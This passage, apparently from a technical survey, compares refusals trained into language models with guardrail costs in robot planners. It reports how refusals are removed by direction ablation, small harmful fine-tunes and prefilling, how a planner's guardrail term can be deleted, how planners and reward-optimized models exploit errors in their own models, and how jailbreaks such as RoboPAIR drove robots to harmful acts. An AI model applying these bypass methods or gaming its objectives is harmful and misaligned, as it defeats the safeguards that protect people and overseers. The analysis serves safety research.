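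| Model | Best of the 11 separate directions | Direction from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% of refusals removed | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 73.5% | 87.1% |

The mixture is still a single direction, so these results partly support Arditi and colleagues. In these models, one direction can remove most refusals if researchers estimate it from varied requests.

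Some models appear not to have such a direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, removing the direction found at the end of the prompt reversed only 4 percent of refusals. Removing a direction averaged over the model's reasoning eliminated 88 percent, but the answers became incoherent. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent open models with their predecessors and finds that the newer ones are not uniformly harder to strip of refusals, so developers can't count on this resistance growing with time.

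*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives the best evidence that refusals can depend on the opening tokens without depending on a single internal direction. In the small models it tests, no single direction, layer or attention head carries the refusal. In one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing any one attention head made no difference. Prefilling the answer was the only intervention that made the models comply in fluent text. The first finding may depend on the search method, since Wollschläger and colleagues had found working directions in the Qwen2.5 family by gradient descent.

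### Recognizing harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues said they did not know what their direction represents, and suggested it could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model can represent harmfulness and refusal at different places in the prompt. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the fixed tokens that follow grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. Leaving out those fixed tokens cut Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0 to 58.9 percent.

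To distinguish the effects of the two directions, the researchers followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the question, adding either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request.

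Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal also. A defense that measures the harmfulness signal would therefore catch some but not all of the jailbreaks that get past the refusal.

### Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can remove refusals for less money than it took to train them. An earlier paper by Qi and others, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), reported that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples undid its refusals and cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. Fine-tuning on harmless datasets also weakened refusals, but less.

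Recent measurements on open models are similar. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned several models on ten harmful examples each. Attacks then succeeded 72 to 79 percent of the time against Qwen2.5 7B, depending on the test, and more than 70 percent of the time against Gemma 2 2B. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) needed 13 examples, one per category of harm, to break every model it tested except Gemma 2. Training on example answers did not break Gemma 2, but training on preferences did. The two papers report different results for Gemma 2, perhaps because their data and training settings differ. All these models are from 2024, so the figures show that the attack still works on models people can download, but not whether it works on the newest ones.

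Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, which helps explain why so little fine-tuning can undo it. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples and examined each token position separately. The loss was highest at the first few tokens, where the model's refusals differed most from the examples, so the updates changed those predictions most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 76.4 percent after four updates and 87.9 percent after six.

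They also tested a way to protect those positions. Their loss multiplies the usual update at position t by a weight

```
w_t = 2 · σ( β_t · [ log p_safe(y_t) − log p(y_t) ] ),    σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

where p_safe is the model before fine-tuning and p is the model now, both given the request and the earlier tokens. At the start the two are equal and w_t is 1, so training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes more likely than it was under p_safe, w_t shrinks and the updates at that position fade. The constant β_t controls how soon. When fine-tuning has made a token e² times as likely (about seven times), the weight is 0.04 if β_t is 2, which the researchers used for positions 2 to 5. It is still 0.90 if β_t is 0.1, which they used after position 5.

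With this loss, the same kind of attack on Llama-2 succeeded 4.6 percent of the time instead of 88.9 percent. The models still learned harmless tasks nearly as well, although Llama-2's accuracy on school mathematics reached 37.4 percent instead of 41.7 percent. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose this loss on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead.

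### A guardrail on every predicted step

A planner's guardrail cost has no special opening, because it applies equally to every predicted state.

A prefilling attack gives a language model the start of a harmful answer, which its training favours finishing. The equivalent for the kettle robot would be to push it halfway along the short route, so that the kettle is already close to the child. The robot then takes a new image and compares the available plans from there. Continuing past the child adds more guardrail cost than backing away, so the push gives the robot no reason to continue. It needs no recovery examples for this, provided that its world model predicts well from such an unusual position.

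This argument is based on the formula, not on experiments, since none of the three planners described earlier has a guardrail cost. It also requires designers to apply the cost equally to every step. Many planning methods discount later steps because predictions about them are less reliable. A guardrail discounted this way would be strong at the start of a plan and weak later, much like Llama-2's safety training.

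### Harm beyond the planning horizon

The guardrail cost is summed only up to the planning horizon, H, so it doesn't include harm that comes later. Trained refusals, by contrast, are weakest after the beginning of an answer.

Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second straight towards a child who is sitting still, and must slow down gently to keep the water in the kettle, by at most 0.25 metres per second each second. Its stopping distance is

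```
v² / (2a) = 1² / (2 · 0.25) = 2 metres
```

The guardrail cost is positive within 1 metre of the child, and the planner looks 1 second ahead. At full speed, it first predicts a violation when the kettle is 2 metres from the child. If it brakes at that moment, it stops where the child is sitting. All its earlier plans had a guardrail cost of zero, and every prediction was correct.

Frequent replanning doesn't solve this, because the robot was already moving too fast to stop when the danger came into view. A longer horizon gives more warning, but a plan can still end just outside the limit at a speed that makes the next violation unavoidable. The remedy is the earlier check that the robot will still have a safe default after each step, which here means being able to brake to a halt in time.

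Slow harms are more difficult. If the robot leaves the kettle at the edge of the table and the child pulls it down an hour later, no short plan will include the accident. Unless designers have written a cost for that particular danger, the planner needs an estimate V of everything after the horizon, which LeCun's critic could supply:

```
Σ (t = 1 to H)  C_guard(ẑt)   +   V(ẑH)
```

V can miss the same kinds of harm as any learned cost. LeCun's hierarchy of planners would also extend the horizon, because its higher levels would plan on a scale of hours.

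The proposed chatbot would have this problem with nearly every answer. It stops acting once it has written its text, but the harm from a bomb recipe comes later, when somebody follows it. Unless the world model predicts what readers will do, the guardrail can only evaluate the text itself.

### A guardrail that reads one direction

If the guardrail cost takes a quantity from the world model's state by a linear formula, it depends on a single direction by construction. The earlier example of a perfect encoder recovered the kettle's distance from the child as (z1 − z2)/√2, which is the component of the state z along the direction v = (1, −1)/√2. That distance was rescaled. If the average distance is 3 metres and the standard deviation is 1 metre, the distance in metres and the guardrail cost are

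```
d = 3 + v · z
C_guard = max(0, 1 − d)
```

Removing v from the state, with the formula that Arditi and colleagues used on language models, makes the component v · z zero, so d is always 3 and the guardrail cost is always 0. The robot can then carry the kettle into the child while its planner computes a distance of 3 metres.

Making that change requires access to the planner's internals. An altered scene or image might push the state in the same direction without that access, which would be an attack on the world model. A nonlinear readout, or several separate readouts, would be harder to disable by accident. But several readouts may add less protection than their number suggests, because the 11 directions Joad and colleagues studied differed considerably and one mixture still removed most refusals. A distance sensor that bypasses the encoder would be a more independent check on the robot's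 present position, but it couldn't check predicted positions.

The nearest existing test of a safety score read from internal activations used a language model, not a planner. Zhao and colleagues built a filter, Latent Guard, that separately averages the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then checks which average a new request is closer to. It caught 75.0 percent of the persuasive jailbreaks that had worked against Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model from Meta, caught 17.8 percent. On jailbreak templates, Latent Guard caught 53.5 percent and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4 percent.

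Fine-tuning on up to 400 harmful examples made the model comply with harmful requests but barely changed its harmfulness signal for them. That is encouraging for a guardrail that relies on this signal, since users can retrain the model. However, the fine-tuning aimed only at making the model comply, and someone who wanted to defeat the guardrail could train against the signal itself.

### Deleting the guardrail

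With access to the planner's code, nobody needs ten examples or a refusal direction. Setting λ to zero leaves

```
a* = argmin over a of   w · C_task(ẑ1, …, ẑH; g)
```

and a hard constraint disappears just as easily when someone raises its limit τ far enough. The edit takes one line and no computing time. By the planner's own estimate, it can't make the robot worse at its task either, because every plan that the guardrail allowed is still available and the search may now find a cheaper one. Removing the refusal direction from a language model usually costs it a little accuracy on TruthfulQA.

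Whether LeCun's guardrails are "immutable" depends on who has access to the planner, since the minimization works with or without any particular term. If the planner runs on a company's servers and customers can only send requests, they cannot remove the guardrail. But they also cannot change the weights of a language model on the same servers, so Arditi and colleagues' edit is impossible for them too. If the company publishes the planner, anyone who downloads it can delete the guardrail term.

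Access is harder to control for robots than for chatbots, because the owner has the hardware at home. A manufacturer could make the robot run only software with the manufacturer's digital signature, or put the guardrail on a separate locked chip that can stop the motors. These are ordinary computer security measures, and how well they protect the guardrail has little to do with whether the robot plans by minimizing a cost.

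Keeping C_guard as a separate term does help a company that lets customers adapt its system. Fine-tuning a language model changes the same weights that produce its refusals. A robot company could let customers train new task costs for their own kitchens and chores without giving them access to C_guard. The company would also have to keep the encoder fixed, because retraining the encoder can make the guardrail's formula wrong.

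## Planners that exploit errors in their own models

A planner can carry out a harmful plan even if nobody attacks it and its guardrail cost covers every danger. Its world model sometimes underestimates a plan's cost, and a search for the lowest-cost plan tends to find those cases. Trained refusals don't have this problem in the same form, because a language model samples an answer instead of comparing thousands of candidates by predicted cost.

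Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are images optimized to make a classifier mislabel them. An adversarial plan needs no attacker because the planner does the optimizing itself. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can also cause such errors by altering the camera image.

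### How a search selects for errors

In a small kitchen, every route to the table may pass too close to the child. Let each candidate plan have a true guardrail cost of 10 when the limit is 7, so that the robot ought to reject them all and put the kettle down. The world model computes each cost with an error that follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An unsafe plan passes if its error is below −3, which happens about once in 740 plans. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N plans passes is

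```
1 − (1 − 0.00135)^N
```

| Candidates | Independent errors | Half the variance shared | One error shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 13% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 17% | 0.1% |

A model that misjudges one plan in 740 would look excellent in tests on randomly chosen plans. But if the robot's candidates include one underestimated plan and no safe one, the robot executes the underestimated plan, because only that plan is predicted to stay within the limit. If the kitchen also has a safe route, the robot still takes the underestimated plan whenever it is faster. Checking the final plan before executing it doesn't help, because the check uses the same wrong prediction.

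The planner of Maes and colleagues evaluates up to 9,000 candidate sequences for a single plan. If their errors were independent, at least one unsafe plan would almost certainly pass. Real candidates resemble each other, so their errors are correlated, which lowers the risk. In the middle column of the table, half of the error's variance comes from a component that all candidates share. In the last column, all candidates have the same error, so trying 1,000 plans is no riskier than trying one, but if that error falls below −3, all 1,000 unsafe plans pass.

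Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Search or Scoring?* that an error shared by all candidate plans doesn't change which one the planner chooses. This is true of a planner that only ranks plans, but a hard constraint compares each plan with a fixed limit, so a shared error can still make the planner accept a plan it should reject.

If the candidates are about equally good in reality and their errors are independent, the cheapest-looking one is better in prediction than in fact by roughly

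```
σ · √(2 log N)
```

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. With σ at 1, the formula gives 3.0 for 100 candidates and 4.3 for 9,000. Because it grows so slowly, a safety margin looks affordable. In the kitchen example, lowering the limit from 7 to 5.7 brings the chance of an unsafe plan passing down to 1 percent for 1,000 candidates, and a limit of 5.3 does the same for 9,000.

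These margins depend on errors being normally distributed and equally large everywhere. A world model usually predicts worse in situations unlike its training data, and the cross-entropy method can move its search toward those situations. If the model underestimates a plan's cost and the plan is among the elites, the next round samples more plans like it, which probably share its error.

### The same effect in reward models

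Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language model training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced them with scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models to predict the larger model's choices between pairs of answers, then trained a language model to score highly on one of the smaller models.

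The small model's score went on rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed the curve

```
R(d) = d · (α − β · log d),    d = √KL
```

where KL is the divergence between the optimized language model and the original, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is twice β, the gain peaks when d is about 2.7 and has disappeared by the time d reaches 7.4. Picking the best-scoring of many answers, without any further training, also gave a rise and then a fall. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping the training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

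They also analysed a simple case in which the small model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, only part of any apparent gain is real:

```
real share = Var(gold) / [ Var(gold) + Var(noise) ]
```

With equal variances, half the gain in score is real, so the gold reward keeps rising, only more slowly than the score. The fall in the experiments therefore needs another explanation, such as errors that grow as the answers become more unusual.

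Later work extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their theory and experiments, the achievable gain grows roughly as

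```
√( min{ log M, K } )
```

where M is the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization mostly exploits errors. Ten times as much data raises log M by only 2.3, so collecting more data permits only slightly more optimization.

Developers can test a language model after this kind of training and before they release it, but nobody can inspect all of a planner's plans in advance.

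### Plans that get worse as the search continues

Tian and colleagues tested for the same rise and fall in planners, using the released world models DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. The tasks included Wall, in which an agent must go through a door into another room, and Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. They tried two search methods, the cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages all its candidates and gives the lower-cost ones more weight.

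Most evaluations execute only the final plan. Tian and colleagues ran each search once, executed its plan after every iteration, and reset the simulator to the same starting point each time. They could then count the problems that an earlier plan solved but the final plan did not.

On Wall with DINO-WM, the success rate of CEM's plan peaked at 56 percent after 11 iterations. It fell to 39 percent after 30 iterations, the planner's normal budget, and to 28 percent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. These are the results for all thirteen combinations of model, task and planner:

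| World model | Task | Planner | Problems solved at some iteration | Share lost by the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 52% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 17% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 152 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 14% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 178 | 8% |
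| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 7% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 48 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 46 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost 14 to 68 percent of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8 percent, including two that lost nothing. The seven include every model and both search methods, so the problem isn't specific to one model or search method.

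Tian and colleagues also executed individual candidates from CEM's search on Wall to check the predicted costs. On average, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44 percent did at iteration 20. The formula for the real share suggests that this drop occurs because the remaining candidates become more alike as the search converges, so their true costs differ less and the model's errors account for more of the ranking. If the errors have a variance of 1, a share of 85 percent corresponds to a true-cost variance of about 5.7, and a share of 44 percent to about 0.8.

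### Why the predictions give no warning

One defense would be to reject plans whose predictions look suspicious. Tian and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well various scores separate failing plans from successful ones. AUROC is the probability that a random failing plan gets a worse score than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube.

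Scores that flag unusual predicted states did little better, with at most 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. The search had already selected plans whose predicted outcome looked like success. The last predicted state of these plans was usually about as close to the training data as a real image is, even though the actions would not produce it.

Some failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data. Limiting every action to the range in the data raised success on Wall from 39 to 52 percent, but lowered it on Cube from 64 to 61 percent and on TwoRoom, another navigation task, from 77 to 70 percent. On Cube, most failing plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. A cap on each movement, like the one in V-JEPA 2-AC, would not exclude such plans.

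### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues propose a fix that compares a plan's actions with its predicted states. They train a small second network, g, to infer the agent's action from two successive states. If the inferred action differs from the planned one, the planned action probably wouldn't lead to the predicted state.

These world models predict one state for every block of five actions, which complicates the comparison. Moving one centimetre five times and moving five centimetres once, then waiting, can lead to the same next state. The network can't tell which of these happened, so it infers only the sum of the five actions. The planner then adds a penalty for the mismatch:

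```
r = average over blocks of ‖ g(ẑt, ẑt+1) − sum of planned actions in block t ‖²

new cost = predicted cost + λ · r
```

λ is the weight of the penalty. If a plan calls for movements that add up to 10 units but its predicted states look like the result of 6, the block contributes 16 to the average. To be chosen, a plan then needs both an attractive predicted result and actions that match it.

On Wall, the check raised CEM's success from 39 to 76 percent and cut the share of lost problems from 52 to 10 percent. On Cube, success rose from 64 to 79 percent. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 56 to 94 percent. In the two main tests the check added between 0.2 and 3.1 percent to planning time and needed no retraining of the world model.

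The check did not significantly improve any of the six combinations that had lost few problems, and some did worse with it. JEPA-WM's success rate on PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped block, fell from 67 to 52 percent. The penalty also misses errors in how the model represents the rest of the scene, because it tests only whether the actions match the predicted movement. It would not detect that a world model had left out the child if the model still predicted the kettle's movement perfectly.

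### The faulty data behind Wall

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions, which the model also learns from, record only one. The model learned both rates and therefore predicted only half the true change in position for each action. Its error on held-out data looked normal, and the planner exploited the mistake by choosing actions that were too large.

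Fine-tuning the model on positions corrected with the simulator raised success from 39 to 82 percent and reduced the share of lost problems to 5 percent. The extreme results for DINO-WM on Wall therefore partly reflect a bad dataset. That dataset doesn't explain the losses on Cube and Reacher, where LeWM also lost many solved problems.

A robot's developers could easily make this kind of mistake, for example by using the wrong unit for one motor. If the kettle robot stands 3 metres from the child and its model predicts only half of each movement, the model predicts that a 2.5-metre move towards the child will end 1.75 metres away. The earlier guardrail cost, max(0, 1 − d), is zero at that distance. The kettle actually ends up half a metre from the child, where the cost is 0.5.

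### Failures of search and failures of prediction

A plan can fail because the planner exploited an error in its model or because the search missed a good plan. Jia and colleagues distinguish the two by using the planner's cost function to score a solution they know works. If that solution's predicted cost is lower than every recorded candidate's, the search missed a plan with a lower predicted cost. Otherwise, the model rated a candidate at least as highly as the working solution, which they call a scoring failure.

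On PushT and Wall, most failures came from the search. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures. The cost function worked well there on the images that the robot actually reached, separating successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but its AUROC was 0.54 on the model's predictions of those images.

They found the same pattern for V-JEPA 2-AC in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The AUROC was 0.97 on real outcomes and 0.38 on predictions, which is worse than guessing. However, most of the tasks were easy. V-JEPA 2-AC solved 80 of the 90, and a robot that stood still would have solved 69.

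Jia and colleagues seem to disagree with Tian and colleagues about Wall, but both can be right, because a final plan may have a lower predicted cost than an earlier plan that worked and still a higher one than the ideal path through the door. Their experimental settings also differed, and CEM solved 61 percent of the problems in Jia and colleagues' version.

Jia and colleagues tested whether changing only the world model could change the type of failure. They kept the PushT tasks and planner the same and rounded the numbers in DINO-WM's predictor to fewer bits. Scoring failures rose from 22 percent of all failures at full precision to 80 percent at six bits and 91 percent at four. Developers often round a model's numbers this way to run it on cheaper hardware, so a planner that was safe in the laboratory might start exploiting errors after its model is compressed for a robot.

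They also gave CEM four times as many samples per round. On PushT, DINO-WM then solved 70 of 96 problems instead of 62. On Metaworld, the larger search found a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but DINO-WM solved 43 instead of 45. JEPA-WM's successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, a difference that could be due to chance.

Gradient descent can exploit errors too. Write the predicted cost of a plan a as its true cost minus the model's optimism, ε(a). The direction in which gradient descent moves is then

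```
−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a)
```

so each update partly improves the plan and partly increases the model's optimism about it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, followed these updates from 720 situations in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot. The true distance from the goal state, on the model's own scale, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 updates. After 90 it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, varied the number of updates at one planning step and counted 9 successes in 16 with 4 updates, 8 with 8, and 7 with 12. All the changes came from a single scene, so this adds little to the evidence.

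Planning by gradient descent does not always exploit model errors more than planning by sampling. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners' predicted rewards with the rewards they received. Every planner overestimated its reward, by between 2.05 and 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon, and the gradient-based methods overestimated by about as much as the others.

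### From task costs to guardrail costs

Tian, Jia and Liu and their colleagues all measured task costs. None of their planners had a guardrail cost, so we can only infer that a guardrail would fail in the same way. The inference is reasonable because both costs depend on the same predicted states. A model that wrongly predicts that an agent has passed through a door can also wrongly predict that a kettle has passed a child at a safe distance.

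The optimization pressure on the task cost and the guardrail cost may differ, though. A planner always searches for a lower task cost. With a soft penalty, it also searches for a lower guardrail cost, so it exploits errors in both. With a hard constraint, lowering the guardrail cost further below the limit doesn't improve the plan. Errors in the guardrail cost then matter most when dangerous plans are quicker than safe ones, because underestimating the danger lets the planner take a shortcut that the limit should have ruled out. In a kitchen where the fastest route is also safe, minimizing the task cost doesn't push the planner toward such errors.

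A guardrail on every predicted step offers some further protection. If a route is dangerous at five steps, the model must underestimate the danger at all five for the plan to pass. This would be very unlikely if the errors were independent, but each prediction builds on the previous one, so an early mistake about the child's position may carry over to all the later steps.

A learned guardrail cost can add errors. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares a small neural network and a simple linear formula as task costs for the same kind of planner. Using the network, the planner succeeded in 98 percent of trials when its world model was accurate. With a less accurate world model, it succeeded in 34 percent of trials using the network and 70 percent using the linear formula. The predicted states had drifted away from those of real images, and the network gave unreliable scores outside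 the range it had learned.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, cites experiments in which agents with learned models and cost limits still broke those limits during training. The planners in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* sometimes violated their limits even with a safety margin. Neither result shows how many of the violations occurred because the search selected plans that the model misjudged. According to the survey, a model's confidence estimates can be accurate on average but inaccurate for the plans that a planner selects, and the studies it reviews did not test those estimates specifically on rare hazards.

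### Limiting the search

Stopping a search early leaves it less time to exploit errors in the model. On Wall, stopping CEM at an iteration chosen on separate problems raised the success rate from 39 to 56 percent. On Cube the rate rose from 64 to 68 percent, and on TwoRoom it didn't change. Designers have to find the right stopping point by testing, and it may change with the task or model. If early stopping were used as a guardrail, the tests would have to count dangerous plans rather than failed tasks.

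Another approach restricts which plans the world model may compare. Liu and colleagues trained a second network on recorded movements to propose plans for reaching a goal, and used the world model only to pick one. They measured how well the model ranked eight candidates from each of three sources. The correlation between its ranking and the true one was −0.03 for plans found by long gradient searches, 0.28 for the network's proposals, and 0.41 for recorded movements. A model can therefore be useless for judging plans that were optimized against it but still somewhat useful for judging others.

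Jia and colleagues also tested a method that didn't use the model to choose actions. They averaged the 30 recorded movements that best matched the robot's starting and goal positions, then executed the average. This solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, while using the model to choose among the same recordings solved at most 87. On Wall, averaging solved only 3 of 64 tasks, because the recorded movements passed through the door at different times and their average often missed it.

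Planning is attractive partly because it can find good actions for situations that nobody has demonstrated, and planners that stay close to recorded behaviour give up some of that ability. Like trained refusals, they also have gaps, because the recordings can't cover every request. For a kettle robot, this may still be a good tradeoff if careful people made the recordings.

### Penalizing uncertainty

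A planner can also avoid plans whose outcome its model doesn't know. The usual method is an ensemble, a group of world models trained separately. Where they have seen little data, their predictions tend to disagree, and the planner adds the disagreement u to the cost:

```
C_guard + κ · u ≤ τ
```

A plan with a computed guardrail cost of 6 and a disagreement of 1 stays within a limit of 7 when κ is 0.5 but exceeds it when κ is 2. According to *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a κ that is too low may not ensure safety, and the theoretically recommended value is so high that sometimes no plan stays within the limit. The paper's method therefore adjusts κ during training by comparing the true cost with the limit. This works in a simulator, but in a kitchen the robot would have to learn from real violations.

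Ensembles miss errors that all their members share. Tian and colleagues tried an ensemble of the released model and four retrained predictors on Wall. Success rose from 39 to 61 percent, less than the round-trip check achieved. If all five learned from the same faulty positions, they may have made many of the same wrong predictions.

The ensemble's disagreement can also shrink while the error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied a common type of world model that predicts many steps ahead in its internal state. When the model started from unfamiliar situations, its predictions tended to drift back towards familiar ones, where the ensemble agreed again, even though the real system had gone somewhere else. The predictions sometimes drifted towards situations with high rewards, so the model also overestimated rewards. DINO-WM and LeWM have a different design,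 and it is unknown whether they drift in the same way.

Robot safety filters use uncertainty to decide when to override another controller's actions. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats very uncertain predictions as unsafe and switches to a fallback. It sets the uncertainty threshold by conformal prediction, which uses errors on a separate set of data. The threshold is reliable for situations like those in that data, but a search may select plans quite unlike them. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead estimates a range for the model's error while the robot is operating and assumes the worst outcome within it. This improved safety in simulation and on real hardware, but the method can still underestimate the first error of a new kind because it bases its estimate on past errors.

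### Replanning

Taking a new image and planning again corrects many failed plans. On Cube, replanning raised CEM's success from 64 to 70 percent, and adding the round-trip check raised it to 81 percent. On Wall, CEM reached 88 percent after its second plan, compared with 39 percent for a single full search. Part of that gain came from the released settings, which stop each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate.

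In these figures, a task counts as solved if the agent eventually reaches its goal. An agent that ends up on the wrong side of a wall can replan and try again, but replanning can't undo an injury such as a scald.

Each time the robot replans, it runs another search that could select a plan whose cost the model underestimates. A pick-and-place run by V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 18 searches. If each search independently had a 1 percent chance of choosing a dangerous plan, the chance of choosing at least one dangerous plan during the run would be about 17 percent. Newer images reduce the risk of each search by making the predictions more accurate, but they don't help if the error comes from a wrong unit or an object that the encoder leaves out. The robot needs a check that doesn't use the world model, such as a distance sensor, to catch those errors.

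## What a user or attacker can still change in a planner

Even when users have no access to the guardrail cost, people can still influence what goes into it. With a hard constraint, every step t of a plan must satisfy

```
C_guard(ẑt; c) ≤ τ,   with ẑt+1 = f(ẑt, at)
```

The user's request determines the goal g in the task cost, and so which plans the planner ranks best. The context c is the information about a place that the guardrail needs to apply its rules there, such as which door is the fire exit. An ordinary user controls g and perhaps part of c. The world model f depends on its training data, so usually only someone who supplies that data or the finished model can change f.

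### From a request to a goal

The goal translator turns a person's words into the task cost. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) mentions two ways researchers already use language models for similar jobs. In one, the model shapes a robot's reward function, which a separate program then optimizes. This is close to what LeCun's planner would need. In the other, the model writes the plan itself as a list of ready-made actions, such as going to a place or inspecting an object.

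A translator built from a language model can be trained to refuse some goals, and users can try to jailbreak it as they do chatbots. Even if a jailbreak makes the translator accept any goal, the jailbreak prompt doesn't change the guardrail cost, which still scores the resulting plan.

Let the kettle robot use the earlier distance rule, C_guard = max(0, 1 − d), with a hard limit of 0.2. The kettle must then stay at least 0.8 metres from the child. Here are two requests from a user who wants to harm the child:

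| Request | Smallest distance d | Guardrail cost | Planner's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the kettle over the child | 0.2 m | 0.8 | rejects the plan |
| Put the kettle down and block the kitchen door during a fire | 3 m | 0 | accepts the plan |

No wording gets the first plan past the rule. The rule doesn't cover doors, so the second plan passes without any attack on the guardrail.

Even the first request can leave the robot in a dangerous position. The planner chooses the acceptable plan with the lowest task cost, which may be to carry the kettle to exactly 0.8 metres from the child and hold it there. With a malicious goal, moving towards danger lowers the task cost, so the search tends to end at the limit, where a small error in the predicted distance is enough to cause an injury. A safer design would first check whether any acceptable plan achieves the goal, and drop the goal if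 none does.

The most harm that any request can cause has an upper bound:

```
worst harm  ≤  largest true harm(a) over all plans a
               whose computed guardrail cost is at most τ
```

A user who can express any goal can make the planner choose the most harmful plan that the guardrail accepts, by asking for something that this plan does best. If the world model predicts correctly, a harmful goal succeeds only where the guardrail cost stays within its limit even though the plan does harm. A soft penalty leaves more room for harm than a hard limit, since users may also be able to raise the weight on the task cost.

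The translator's refusal is still useful. A good translator would probably refuse a plain request to block a door during a fire, even though the distance rule allows it. But someone who disguises the purpose of the request can get past both the translator and the rule.

### Robots that obeyed jailbroken language models

In some existing robots, a language model chooses the actions, and the model's trained refusal is the main safeguard. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) attacked three such systems in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*. NVIDIA's Dolphins, a language model for self-driving, takes a short video as input and writes a driving plan. Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, used GPT-4o to plan its actions. Unitree's Go2, a commercial robot dog, takes spoken commands and, as far as the researchers could tell, used GPT-3.5.

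The researchers chose seven harmful tasks for each system, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each task five times. These are the numbers of successes in 35 attempts:

| Attack | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Same actions, with details left out | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed template around the request | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR, an automated attack on chatbots | 9 | 5 | 17 |
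| RoboPAIR, its version for robots | 35 | 35 | 35 |

In RoboPAIR, one language model keeps rewriting the request, another judges the reply, and a third checks that the robot can run the resulting code. PAIR lacks that check and often produced commands the robot didn't support. An attack on Dolphins counted as a success if the model wrote out a dangerous plan, and no car moved. For the Go2, the robot had to physically carry out the action.

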